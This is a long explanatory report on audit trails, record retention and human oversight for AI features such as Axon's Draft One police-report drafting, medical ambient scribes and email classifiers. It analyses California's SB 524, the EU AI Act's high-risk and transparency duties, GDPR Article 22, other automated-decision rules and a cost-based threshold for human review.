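An earlier version of the bill, summarised in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 524* (2025), required the AI program to maintain the audit trail. The final law puts that duty on the police agency, so the agency breaks the law if it buys a product that doesn't keep the required records or leaves the relevant setting off.

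*From Weapons to Events* (2026), a paper on AI that analyses police footage, lists what a person needs to contest an AI-generated claim: that AI generated it, which footage and which part of it the claim rests on, the model version, the log of the output, and the error rates in similar conditions. California's law covers the disclosure that AI was used, the footage and, through the first draft, the output. It gives a defendant no right to the exact part of the footage, the model version or the error rates. Error rates could matter a great deal for a recording of a noisy street, because the system in the paper did worse on shouting and crowds.

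### What Draft One keeps now

Axon added draft retention in December 2025. Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026), dated 18 May, describes a report from which agencies can download the original drafts. Retention is off by default so that Draft One doesn't start storing drafts before an agency has updated its policies. It saves only the original draft, before the officer inserts it into the police report and starts editing. Agencies can now also run a report of Draft One use across all their officers, which closes one of the gaps EFF found.

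A lawyer who has both the first draft and the signed report can see what changed. That doesn't always reveal who wrote what, because officers can now add details before the model writes. Draft One suggests questions, the officer types or dictates answers, and the model works them into the narrative. According to the guide, the program does not store these additions. The audit trail shows only that the officer made additions.

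Suppose a signed report from the Australian case had included the threats. There are at least three ways they could have got there:

| What happened | Saved first draft | Signed report |
|---|---|---|
| The model misread the audio and the officer missed it | Threats | Threats |
| The officer changed the text while editing | No threats | Threats |
| The officer typed "threats" before the model wrote | Threats | Threats |

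The first and third cases leave the same two texts. The audit trail would show that the officer in the third case had added something, but an officer in the first case might also have added details, such as the weather. A person reading the drafts could blame the model for the officer's claim, which is a smaller version of the problem EFF originally raised.

Officers can generate a draft from typed or dictated details, without any recording, if their agency permits it. There is then no footage or stored input to check the draft against, and the "first draft" is the oldest surviving version of the officer's account. California's law defines a first draft as one produced "solely" by AI, so an agency might argue that a draft built on an officer's notes doesn't qualify. That argument looks weak, because the law expressly applies to systems that turn an officer's dictated report into a narrative.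 But the law doesn't expressly require anyone to keep the dictation.

Two other settings are meant to make officers read the draft. An agency can require them to change at least 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of the words, or only warn those who change fewer. Moving or deleting words counts as changing them. In a 400-word draft, the 10% minimum is 40 words, and an officer could meet it by swapping two paragraphs. Correcting the sentence about threats would change only a few words. At the 40% minimum, an officer with a good draft would have to change 160 words and might make it worse.

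An agency can also have Draft One insert absurd errors that an officer must remove before submitting the report. One of Axon's examples is a spy network of "highly trained squirrels". Phoenix police were using planted errors in a trial that began in October 2026, and a city councilwoman told ABC15 that this means an officer can't "just check a box" (*Phoenix police launch AI pilot program using body-worn camera audio*, 2026). But an officer can delete an absurd error without comparing any of the report with the recording.

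Some officers may not be able to make that comparison. By default, Axon lets people in a user role newly created by an agency read transcripts but not watch the footage. They can still use Draft One if the agency permits it. An officer who was at the scene can check the draft against memory, but an agency can also let staff write drafts from colleagues' recordings. The person who signs may then have neither seen the incident nor watched the video.

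### Does it save time, and are the reports any better?

Axon's main selling point is saving time. At the launch, Axon reported that agencies in trials had saved about an hour per officer per day, and it quoted a sergeant in Fort Collins, Colorado, who said report-writing time had fallen by 82%. KQED reported figures from the same department of eight minutes per report instead of 23, which is a 65% cut. Neither percentage comes from a randomised comparison.

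*No Man's Hand* (2024), a trial led by the criminologist and former police officer Ian Adams, found that Draft One made no measurable difference to how long officers took to write reports. Police in Anchorage, Alaska, also reported no real time savings, according to EFF. But a police sergeant in Heber City, Utah, says the tool saves him six to eight hours a week. Some officers may save time while others lose it, leaving the average unchanged, but an agency that expects every officer to gain an hour a day will probably be disappointed.

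The evidence on quality is mixed. *Auto-Drafting Police Reports from Noisy ASR Outputs* (2025), a paper by developers of a drafting system, describes a blind comparison of 113 pairs of reports. Reports written with the system scored higher on all six measures, but only two of the differences were statistically significant, including the one for terminology (4.20 against 3.97).

In 2026 Adams and colleagues gave 80 reports from a randomised trial to 92 supervisors without telling them which ones AI had helped write. The supervisors averaged almost 22 years' experience approving reports. They found no overall difference in quality but rated the AI-assisted reports lower on accuracy. Adams told the ACLU, a civil-liberties group that opposes these tools, that the effect would move a report from about the 50th percentile to the 36th.

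That result needs some caution. The supervisors rated how accurate the reports seemed, which is not the same as finding errors. The p-value was 0.038, which is fairly weak evidence when researchers test several qualities at once. Adams and colleagues add that all six ratings went in the same direction, which would happen by chance only about 3% of the time if they were independent. The ratings probably aren't independent, because a supervisor who dislikes a report is likely to mark it down on several counts.

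The more useful finding for record-keeping is that the supervisors identified the AI-assisted reports no better than chance. Readers can't rely on a report's style to tell whether AI helped write it, so they need a disclosure like California's.

### AI-written clinical notes

Doctors increasingly use a similar tool called an ambient scribe. It records a consultation, transcribes it and drafts a note for the patient's record. The doctor edits and signs the note, which usually stays in the record for years. Suppliers typically delete the recording much sooner, some as soon as they have a transcript and others after days or weeks. Practice also varies for transcripts and drafts.

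In May 2025, a doctor told two California legislative committees about an error made by an AI scribe. A patient with HIV had mentioned pine needles in the yard, and the scribe wrote that the patient was an "intravenous drug user". The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection attributes this to a statistical association between HIV and needles. If the doctor had signed the note, the next doctor to read it would probably have accepted the drug use as part of the patient's history. Without the recording, the patient could deny it but would struggle to prove what was actually said.

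Keeping the draft is therefore more useful in medicine than in policing, where footage usually survives for a while. If the draft contains the drug claim, the patient can at least show that software introduced it, and anyone can find the mention of pine needles if the transcript also survives.

Studies have found that scribes save less time than the marketing suggests. A December 2024 study cited by the committee found that doctors saved 5 to 20 minutes a day. According to Adams's summary for the ACLU, a 2026 study found that scribes saved about 13 minutes per eight hours of scheduled appointments and did not reduce after-hours work.

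However, researchers can't tell from the time saved how many errors remain in the signed notes. To measure that, they need the recording or transcript, the draft and the signed version of the same note. A clinic that deletes its recordings, transcripts and drafts within days can't check last year's notes if it later learns of a fault in the software.

Some evidence on how people edit AI drafts comes from video description. In *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* (2026), beginners corrected AI-written descriptions for blind and partially sighted viewers. Only one of 13 editors corrected a draft that had "turn the paper 45 degrees" where the video showed 90 degrees. They did better when an instruction was conspicuously missing, but some of their edits introduced new problems. Doctors know their subject and took part in the conversation, so they should catch more errors. But most of the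 beginners missed a plausible wrong detail, and "intravenous drug user" is fairly plausible in a note about HIV.

### When a label decides how long a record lasts

Automatic filing can destroy a record without anybody writing a false word. Most organisations have a *retention schedule*, a table of how long to keep each type of record. An AI feature can connect a message to that schedule in four steps:

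1. The program predicts a category for the message.
2. The schedule assigns a period to that category.
3. The clock starts, for example when the message arrives or the case closes.
4. When the period ends, the program deletes the message, sometimes after asking a person to approve.

Suppose the housing association keeps parking correspondence for one year and repairs records for six. The program filed the tenant's thread under "Parking" in March 2026, so it deletes the thread in March 2027. In 2028 she sues over the ceiling. The association's deletion log shows a parking thread deleted on the right day under the one-year rule, and only the category is wrong. The association followed its normal rules, which is often what a court asks about when it suspects an organisation of destroying evidence.

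An organisation that expects a lawsuit can suspend deletion of its records, which lawyers call a *legal hold*. But a hold on everything filed under "Repairs" would miss this thread. The classifier in the example marks 30 urgent repairs a month as routine. If the program also files those reports under categories that are deleted after a year, the association will lose about 360 reports of urgent repairs a year.

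Microsoft Purview can apply retention labels automatically, using keywords or a trained classifier, and administrators can require a person to approve deletions. Approval helps only if that person opens some of the messages, and a list of 800 year-old threads all labelled "Parking" gives them no reason to open any particular one.

Draft One poses a similar risk. An agency can set the program to delete saved drafts when the agency deletes the footage behind them. If the agency keeps footage for two years and reports for ten, that setting deletes the drafts eight years earlier than California's law allows. Axon warns agencies with such schedules not to turn the setting on. In Axon's own records system, drafts also disappear completely if staff redact a narrative while sealing part of a case, unless someone downloads them first.

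The US National Archives' Capstone approach to government email avoids part of the problem. Agencies that use it decide how long to keep messages mainly by whose account they are in, not by what each message is about. They keep senior officials' email permanently and delete most other email after a set number of years. The association could similarly keep everything in the repairs inbox for six years, whatever the classifier predicts. It would then hold thousands of parking queries for longer than it needs them, which privacy law generally discourages. The association could reasonably limit the rule to inboxes where a wrong deletion could cause somebody to lose a legal claim.

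If an organisation lets a model choose a record's category, it should be able to show later how the model was working at the time. InterPARES, an international research project on keeping digital records trustworthy, uses the term *paradata* for documentation of the procedures and tools used to process records, and of the people responsible. A good audit trail for the association's classifier would already contain most of this documentation, including the test results. The National Archives of Australia advises government agencies to manage records created with AI as they would other official records.

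Paradata describes the process as a whole, so one file can cover every message that a given version sorted. It can't restore the tenant's thread, but if the tests show that version 4.2 often filed leaks under "Parking", the association will know not to treat a missing repairs record as proof that she never reported a leak.

### Every draft, or only the signed version?

Keeping only the signed version has advantages. A signature identifies the text a person has accepted responsibility for, and everyone can work from that one account. Drafts may contain false accusations, or medical details that a doctor rightly removed. An agency that keeps drafts has more to secure, search and hand over in court. People may also write less freely if they know every deleted phrase will be kept.

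Saving storage space is a poor reason to delete drafts, as it is for logs. At 500 words each, the first drafts of the 3,000 reports that Palm Beach found would take up around 9 megabytes.

The comparison with word processors is better, but it supports deleting the officer's intermediate versions, not the model's first draft. The officer's versions add little because the officer who signs can answer questions about them. Nobody can cross-examine the model, and running it again may produce a different draft. An agency also needs the first AI draft to count the tool's errors and see how many its officers corrected.

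The best records to keep for a police report are therefore the footage and transcript, anything the officer typed or dictated before the AI wrote its first draft, that draft, and the signed report. California requires the first draft, the signed report and a record of which footage was used. Adding the officer's typed and dictated details would improve this requirement, and they take up even less space than the draft.

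A hospital has a stronger case for deleting recordings, because they contain everything a patient said, including remarks that don't belong in a medical record. It could still keep the transcript and the draft until the patient has had a chance to read and dispute the signed note, and longer if the patient disputes it.

The housing association doesn't need to save every draft for 10,000 messages a month. But in the earlier example, the drafting tool added a promise to call about the leak within 24 hours, and the officer changed it to 48. For that message, the association should keep the officer's original words, the tool's version and the text the tenant received, each a short sentence, for as long as it keeps the repair file.

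## Which features the law requires to be logged and overseen

Unlike California's law on AI-written police reports, the European Union's AI Act covers almost every kind of software, but it requires logs and human oversight only for "high-risk" systems. Whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on its *intended purpose*, the use its provider describes in the instructions, advertising and technical documentation. Two email classifiers with identical code can therefore be subject to different requirements if their providers sell them for different uses.

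A system can count as high-risk because it is part of a regulated product, such as a safety component of a lift, or because its intended purpose matches a use listed in Annex III. The annex covers eight areas, including employment, essential services, policing and migration. Email and office programs would normally count as high-risk only under Annex III. The Act applies in the EU, so this example assumes the housing association is in Ireland.

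The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, illustrates these categories with many examples. The guidelines won't be binding even when final, because only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative reading of the Act. Secure Privacy, which sells compliance software, reports that the Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of 2026. The Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) still described the guidelines as a draft on 12 November.

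### What providers and deployers have to do

Four articles of the Act contain most of the duties on logging and oversight:

| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | A system that records events automatically throughout its life |
| 14 | Provider | A design that lets people oversee the system while it is in use |
| 19 | Provider | Keeping the logs it controls for at least six months |
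| 26 | Deployer | Trained overseers, monitoring, and keeping the logs it controls for at least six months |

Article 12 does not specify which fields most systems must log. The log must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and help both the provider and the deployer monitor the system. Only remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces from street cameras, has a minimum list of fields: when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match, and who verified the result.

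A log for the repairs classifier could hardly serve these aims without the model version and the output, so a careful provider would include both. But a log could satisfy Article 12 and still fall well short of an audit trail, because the article doesn't mention approvals, such as the one the head of repairs gave for version 4.1, or require hash chains or any other protection against later edits.

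Under Article 14, the people overseeing a system must be able to:

- understand its abilities and limits well enough to notice malfunctions
- stay aware of the tendency to trust automated output too much
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- stop the system safely.

An officer can easily override the label on a message they have opened, but not a "routine" label they never see, so the program would also need to show which messages it had demoted. Article 26 requires the deployer to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Experiments would need to test whether such people catch errors.

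The deployer must also tell people when it uses an Annex III system to make, or help make, decisions about them. Under Article 86, anyone significantly affected by such a decision can ask for an explanation of the system's role in it. These two duties would help the tenant most, since she can't ask about a classifier she doesn't know about.

The six-month minimum applies unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. Six months from 3 March, when the program labelled the tenant's message, is 184 days, so an audit log with Microsoft's 180-day retention would lose the entry four days too early. The duty covers only logs under an organisation's control, and with an online email program, most logs are probably on the provider's servers.

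### Dates, standards and older systems

These duties don't apply yet. The Act was originally due to apply them to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the start to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The regulation gives late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities as the reasons. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that the new dates apply whether or not the standards are ready.

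Standards matter here because Article 12 is general. If a provider follows a harmonised standard published in the EU's Official Journal, the law presumes that its system meets the matching requirement. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026, and the rest were still in development.

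The standards still in draft include prEN 18229-1, a European standard on logging, transparency and human oversight, and ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on AI system logs. Even a finished international standard wouldn't give a provider the legal presumption of conformity until the EU had adopted it as a harmonised standard. Until then, each provider has to decide for itself which events Article 12 covers.

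High-risk systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt from the duties until their design changes significantly. This rule suits a machine that stays the same for ten years, but an online email program changes constantly, and its provider and a regulator could disagree about whether a particular update was significant. Systems intended for public authorities don't get this open-ended exemption, and their providers and deployers have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

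### Does Annex III cover a repairs inbox?

The Act applies only to software that infers from its input how to produce an output. If an officer writes a mail rule that moves every message containing "permit" to the "Parking" folder, the rule infers nothing, so it is probably not an AI system. The rule would also have misfiled the tenant's thread, as the classifier did.

The classifier does infer, so the next step is to check whether Annex III lists its use. Emergency calls seem the closest match. The European Commission's high-risk examples include a system that analyses queued emergency calls and alerts a call-taker to the life-threatening ones. The system is high-risk even though the call-taker decides what to do. The association's classifier does much the same job when it picks urgent repairs out of 10,000 messages.

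However, the Commission takes its definition of an emergency call from EU telecoms law, where it means contacting an official answering point to get help from the emergency services. A text message can count, but an email to a landlord doesn't, even if it describes water next to a light fitting.

Another possible match is the entry on essential public benefits and services, which the Commission reads as including social housing. It covers systems that public authorities, or others on their behalf, use to evaluate eligibility or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim a benefit. The Commission treats these specific uses as the exhaustive list, and slow repairs aren't among them. The heading above the entry refers more broadly to the "enjoyment" of essential services, and a tenant could fairly argue that a wet kitchen ceiling interferes with hers, but on the Commission's reading the heading alone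 doesn't bring a system within the entry.

So the high-risk rules most likely don't require logging or oversight for the classifier that marked the leak "routine". That may change if the association uses the same program on housing applications. The Commission classes a system that evaluates such applications for eligibility, urgency and priority as high-risk, because it directly affects access to a home.

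The association would still have to be acting as a public authority or on behalf of one. A private body can count as an authority if it performs services of public interest and has powers that ordinary private bodies lack. It acts on an authority's behalf if the authority delegates work to it or asks for its support in specific cases. Choosing tenants from the council's waiting list at the council's request would probably qualify. Repairing its own flats wouldn't, even where the law requires the repairs, because the association does that as a landlord.

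Two other entries in Annex III apply whether or not the organisation using the AI is a public authority. One covers scoring people's creditworthiness, so a program that predicts whether applicants can pay their rent could be high-risk for any landlord. The other covers filtering job applications and assigning work based on employees' behaviour or personal traits. An association that used its email program to shortlist caretakers or to give difficult repairs to "reliable" officers would need to check both uses against this entry.

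### How a listed feature can still be exempt

Under Article 6(3), a provider can exempt a system whose use appears in Annex III if the system meets at least one of four conditions. It must perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of a completed human activity, detect patterns in past decisions without replacing or influencing those decisions unless a person properly reviews the case, or do preparatory work for an assessment. The European Commission reads these conditions narrowly because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights.

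Its example of a procedural task comes from visa applications. A system can scan the documents in each file, convert them into searchable text, put them into fixed folders such as "identity documents" or "travel itinerary", and mark exact duplicates. The system loses the exemption if it ranks documents by evaluating them, hides any of them, labels them "useful" or "less useful", suggests next steps, or judges credibility.

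In the association's applications inbox, filing payslips under "Proof of income" or returning a form because a box is empty would pass this test. Marking an application "urgent" or "routine" would fail, because the label is a judgement about how much attention the application deserves.

The condition on improving completed work requires that a person has already reached a result. In one example the Commission treats as exempt, managers decide on promotions and write their reasons, then software clarifies the wording and a manager checks it again. The software must not change anybody's rights or their legal or economic position. A drafting tool that turned "we will consider your application" into "we will offer you a flat" would not meet the condition.

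Software that looks for patterns in past decisions can check whether officers gave similar families similar priority, but only after the officers have finished, and it may only flag discrepancies for someone to review properly. Software that does preparatory work must not influence the decision either. A tool that shows an officer the general rules on social housing can be exempt, but a chatbot that applies the law to the applicant's case is high-risk because its answer can decide the outcome.

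### Adding a person, splitting the software and judging the applicant

According to the Commission, a provider can't avoid the duties by having an employee approve every output, because a person at the end of the process doesn't change what the system is for. The Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so it would be odd if adding it made them exempt. Human involvement can at most help to show that the system's task is procedural, preparatory or an improvement to finished work.

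The Commission's examples on summaries do not fit this principle neatly. The Commission exempts a tool that summarises medical reports for an official deciding on healthcare benefits, partly because the official must review the relevant information in the reports before deciding. The exemption therefore depends on the official reading the reports. In the association's inbox, the officer read "permit query" and moved on. If officers treat applications in the same way, the summary determines which facts they consider, and leaving out a medical need has the same effect as hiding the document that describes it.

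This is probably the weakest exemption for office software. A provider can write "users must check the original" in its instructions, which help to define the intended purpose, but it can't make people follow them. The exemption would be easier to justify if the Commission required the program to show the source text beside the summary.

Providers also can't avoid the rules by dividing a system into harmless-looking parts. Suppose one module labels applications, another ranks them by label, a third summarises them and a fourth sends replies. The Commission treats the four modules as one system if their combined purpose or joint output materially influences a decision about an individual. It treats AI agents that coordinate a series of actions the same way. A translation tool or duplicate finder can keep its exemption if it is truly separable and doesn't feed the part that influences decisions.

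A feature that profiles people can't use the exemption. EU law defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, reliability, finances or likely behaviour. Sorting applicants by age or household size doesn't necessarily count, but predicting who will pay late does. The law is less clear about a ranking that moves applicants up because they write often and answer quickly. This probably counts as profiling if the program treats those habits as signs of reliability, but may not if it only puts the newest message first.

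The profiling rule applies only to systems already covered by Annex III, so profiling alone doesn't make a system high-risk. For example, an inbox for repair requests could rank tenants by how patient they seem and still fall outside the high-risk duties.

The exemptions make no difference to the repairs inbox, which Annex III doesn't cover in the first place. For the applications inbox, assuming that the association works on a council's behalf, the likely results are:

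| Feature | Likely status in the applications inbox | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Filing by document type | Exempt | Narrow procedural task |
| Returning incomplete forms | Exempt | Narrow procedural task |
| Polishing an officer's finished letter | Exempt | Improves completed work |
| Summarising an application | Exempt only if officers check the original | Otherwise it shapes the decision |
| Marking "urgent" or "routine" | High-risk | Judges the application |
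| Ranking by need or predicted reliability | High-risk | Affects priority, and may involve profiling |
| All of these working together | High-risk | Joint output influences the decision |

The provider assesses its own system. If it claims an exemption, it must document its reasons before selling the system, and register the system in an EU database. The Commission had proposed dropping the registration requirement, but the Digital Omnibus kept it in a simpler form. National authorities can ask for the assessment, order corrections, and fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the rules.

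The association can look in the database before buying. The database will include Annex III systems whose providers decided they were harmless and therefore exempt. A classifier sold only for repairs messages, such as the one that missed the leak, won't be listed because it is outside Annex III.

### Does intended purpose suit office software?

Intended purpose is a reasonable test for specialised products. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants knows what customers will do with it, and can build in logs and a way to override the ranking. Providers can also apply the test before they sell anything, which matters because they have to design the logging by then.

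Office software fits the test poorly because people use it for nearly everything. An assistant marketed as a way to "get through your inbox" may rank job applications one day and lunch invitations the next. If the provider can cite the lunch invitations, it escapes duties that would apply to a specialised product for ranking job applications.

The European Commission seems to have seen this problem. Under its draft, a system counts as high-risk if the provider presents it as broadly applicable and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, particularly where those uses are feasible and foreseeable. A sentence in the terms of service isn't enough if the advertising promotes the excluded use. Three hypothetical providers show how this would work:

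- One sells an assistant for "every message your organisation receives", without limits. The draft would treat its purpose as including housing applications, so it is high-risk.
- One excludes housing applications in its terms but advertises with a video of a housing officer ranking applicants. The exclusion fails.
- One excludes them clearly and consistently in all its documents. Its assistant isn't high-risk on that account.

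If the association uses the third product for housing applications anyway, it changes the intended purpose and can take on the provider's duties under Article 25. It would then be responsible for logging inside a model whose internals it can't access. The original provider must normally supply documentation to help, but not if it clearly ruled out turning its product into a high-risk system. A small customer of a large software company can therefore be left without the information it needs to carry out these duties.

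On the other hand, the draft's approach could go too far by making a broadly marketed assistant high-risk even though most customers use it for harmless sorting. Providers would have to carry out risk management, testing and a formal assessment of the whole product, and might respond by removing useful features. A universal duty would be excessive because some features, such as spam filters, don't need a trained overseer. The Commission similarly defends the short list in Annex III as a way to avoid unnecessary burdens on most AI systems.

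The draft partly answers this in its treatment of credit scores. If a score has several purposes, only the high-risk purpose has to meet the requirements. Under the same rule, an office software provider could add full logging and oversight when a customer turns on sorting for job or housing applications, without adding them for lunch invitations.

Both sides tend to treat the high-risk duties as a single package, but logging costs much less than trained oversight and formal assessments. The AI Act has no middle category for features that need only logging. A light duty to log any feature that sets priorities or acts in someone's name would give the tenant a record without classifying every inbox as high-risk.

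### Rules that look at the decision instead

Other laws depend more on how an organisation uses the output. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions apply to contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises. In the first two cases, the person can demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

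In the SCHUFA case, decided in December 2023, the Court of Justice made it harder to avoid the rule by relying on the word "solely". SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A bank refused a woman a loan after receiving her score. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the agency could say it had made no decision, and the bank couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated.

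There is a similar division between the association and its email provider. Officers rely strongly on the "routine" label because they have nothing else to go on for a message they don't open. But the ruling concerned a score about ability to pay, so applying it to a repairs label requires an argument by analogy. The tenant would also have to show a significant effect. A late acknowledgement is probably too minor, but two weeks without a safe kitchen might be enough.

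Article 22 of the GDPR doesn't require a log of every label. But in February 2025 the EU Court of Justice held, in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, that a person can get an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. An organisation without records will find it hard to give that explanation.

California uses a narrower test in its regulations on automated decision-making technology, which state officials approved in September 2025. The regulations cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making about housing, lending, education, employment or healthcare. People generally get advance notice, a way to opt out (with exceptions) and access to information about how the technology reached its result. Businesses that already use such technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

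Human review exempts the technology from these rules only if the reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it with other relevant information and has authority to change the decision. An officer who clicks "approve" without reading wouldn't meet this test, but one who reads the application and then relies heavily on the score might, although SCHUFA's reasoning could still apply in Europe. An earlier draft also covered technology that "substantially facilitated" a human decision, but the state privacy agency removed that wording from the final rules.

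The Californian regulations exclude spam filters, spellcheckers and spreadsheets unless they replace human decision-making. This is a sensible rule for ordinary software because it depends on what the tool does in each case. The regulations probably still wouldn't cover the repairs label, because delaying a repair is not granting or refusing housing. The state's privacy law also wouldn't normally cover a non-profit housing association, because it applies mostly to commercial businesses.

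Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which applies to federal departments, makes the duties grow with the likely harm. A department completes a questionnaire about its system and receives a score that places it on one of four levels:

| Level | Share of maximum score | Typical impact | Who can make the final decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Up to 25% | Little, brief and reversible | The system |
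| II | 26–50% | Moderate, short-term and probably reversible | The system |
| III | 51–75% | High and difficult to reverse | A person |
| IV | 76–100% | Very high and irreversible | A person |

The directive covers systems that assist an official as well as those that decide alone. It would not apply to a housing association, but its scale helps in assessing the repairs inbox. Almost all of the 10,000 monthly messages would belong on Level I if the association scored them one by one. Electrical faults and collapsing ceilings are difficult or impossible to reverse, which suggests Level III or IV. The association would miss these cases if it answered the questionnaire for the average message, so it should answer for the urgent repairs that the classifier can overlook.

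The four sets of rules treat the same feature differently:

| Rule | What brings a feature in | Can a human reviewer take it out? | The repairs label |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk duties | The provider's purpose matches Annex III | No | Outside |
| GDPR, Article 22 | An automated decision has a significant effect | Yes, if the person really decides | Possibly covered after a serious delay |
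| California | Technology replaces a human decision on housing, jobs or similar matters | Yes, if the reviewer understands and can change the result | Probably outside |
| Canada | A federal department uses it in an administrative decision | No, but the level determines when a person must decide | Outside, though the scale is a useful guide |

Rules based on actual use fit office software better in principle, because they depend on what the feature is used for. They also put much of the work on the deployer, who may not know that an update has switched the feature on. The provider knows about the feature but doesn't know that a deployer is using it on, for example, housing applications. A workable law for embedded features needs to give each of them duties that match what they know. The provider should supply the log and announce changes, and the deployer should assess how the feature affects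 the people whose messages the deployer receives.

### What people must be told

Article 50 of the AI Act has imposed disclosure duties since 2 August 2026, whether or not a system is classified as high-risk. The Commission's guidelines on these duties appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 12 November, according to Jones Walker's *Label Me This* (2026).

If an AI system interacts directly with people, its provider must design it so that they know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. El Español's *Etiquetar la IA* (2026), a column about the guidelines, reports that a vague label such as "assistant" isn't enough and that AI agents must disclose whom they act for. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Transparency* lists several exceptions, including simple automatic replies and tools that help a person who gives the final response.

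The acknowledgement promising the tenant an answer in ten working days used a fixed template, so it would probably be exempt as a simple automatic reply. An AI draft that an officer checks and sends would also be exempt. But nobody read the assistant's email to the tenant about parking permits before it was sent from the officer's account, so Article 50 probably requires the provider to make clear that an AI system sent it. Under the guidelines, the assistant should also say that it was acting for the association.

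Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must also mark the output so that other software can detect it as AI-generated. Generative systems on the market before August had until 2 December 2026 to comply, as William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) explains. Standard editing aids are exempt, and so are changes that don't substantially alter the input or its meaning.

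This exception would cover correcting the spelling in "Someone will call about the leak", but not changing it to a promise that the repairs team will make contact within 24 hours, because the officer had set no deadline. One drafting button can do either, so the provider can't rely on the exception for the whole feature. The mark is meant for software to read, and the tenant wouldn't see it. A separate duty requires a visible label on AI-written text published to inform the public about matters of public interest, but it doesn't cover a letter to one person.

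Article 50 doesn't cover the label or the ranking, because the classifier doesn't converse with the tenant or write anything she receives. The association therefore doesn't have to tell her under Article 50 that AI marked her report of the leak "routine", although it may have to tell her that AI wrote an email about parking.

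## When software should hand a case to a person

The law probably doesn't require anyone to oversee the classifier that marked the tenant's leak "routine", so the housing association has to decide when an officer should check the classifier's work. It needs an *intervention threshold*, a stated condition at which the software either passes a case to a person or stops. "Ask a person if in doubt" is too vague because it doesn't specify how much doubt is too much or what the person should then do.

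### Five ways for people to intervene

| Intervention | In the housing association | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before an action | An officer reads a reply before the program sends it | Every case waits, including those the software got right |
| Review of a sample | An officer checks some of the "routine" messages each week | Most errors fall outside the sample |
| Override of a single result | An officer changes one label from "routine" to "urgent" | The classifier may make the same mistake tomorrow |
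| Shutdown of a feature | The administrator turns the classifier off | Staff lose the correct labels too |
| Appeal by an affected person | The tenant asks the association to look at her message again | She has to know that something went wrong |

A threshold can trigger four kinds of human intervention. When a confidence score is low, the software can hold a reply for approval or show a label to an officer who can override it. A model update can trigger a sample check, and a run of errors can trigger a shutdown. An appeal starts with the affected person, so the association can only make it easy to appeal.

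People who can override a result often can't shut the feature down. In Office programs, employees may be able to change an automatic confidentiality label on one file, but they can't turn the labels off entirely, according to Microsoft's *Sensitivity labels are automatically applied or recommended for your files and emails*. That makes sense for a security rule, but an employee who keeps finding wrong labels can only correct them file by file and has to persuade an administrator to fix the cause.

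A shutdown also needs a fallback. If the association turned its classifier off, officers would have to work through 10,000 messages a month in order of arrival, with 300 urgent repairs scattered among them.

### When a check is worth its cost

Whether a check is worthwhile depends on four quantities:

- *q*, the chance that the software's output is wrong
- *C*, the cost of that error
- *r*, the cost of one review
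- *d*, the chance that the reviewer catches the error if there is one.

Without a review, the expected loss is *qC*. With a review, the association pays *r* and still suffers the errors that the reviewer misses, so the expected loss is *r* + *q*(1 − *d*)*C*. The review is worth having if the second figure is smaller than the first, which simplifies to *qdC* > *r*. The threshold is therefore

*q* > *r*/(*dC*).

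Suppose an officer's five-minute review costs £2, and a missed urgent repair costs £400 in extra damage and compensation. If officers catch every error, a message is worth reviewing when the chance that its "routine" label is wrong exceeds 2/400, or 0.5%. If they catch half, the threshold rises to 1%. Fewer messages are worth reviewing when officers are less reliable, because each £2 review prevents less loss on average.

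The classifier marks 9,500 messages a month "routine", and 30 of them report urgent repairs. Suppose that 24 of those 30 are among the 1,000 messages the classifier was least sure about:

| Messages reviewed | Missed repairs among them | Cost of review | Saved if *d* = 1 | Saved if *d* = ½ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 9,500 | 30 (0.32%) | £19,000 | £12,000 | £6,000 |
| The 1,000 most doubtful | 24 (2.4%) | £2,000 | £9,600 | £4,800 |
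| The other 8,500 | 6 (0.07%) | £17,000 | £2,400 | £1,200 |

Reviewing every case loses money even if officers catch every error, but reviewing only the 1,000 doubtful cases saves money even if they miss half. Even when reviewing a batch saves money overall, reviewing some of its cases may cost more than it saves. If the last 500 of the 1,000 contained only two missed repairs, reviewing them would cost £1,000 and save at most £800, so the association should review only the first 500.

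Reviewers can also change right answers to wrong ones, which the formula does not include. If officers wrongly upgrade 1% of the correct labels they check, and each needless call-out costs £50, these errors add about 50p to the average cost of a review. If officers make no other mistakes, this raises the threshold from 0.5% to roughly 0.6%.

### Chow's rule and selective prediction

Engineers worked out a version of this rule long before office software included AI. Chow (1957) analysed a character-reading machine by assigning weights to errors, rejections and correct recognitions. His *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) set out the best rule for rejecting cases and the general relation between the error rate and the rejection rate.

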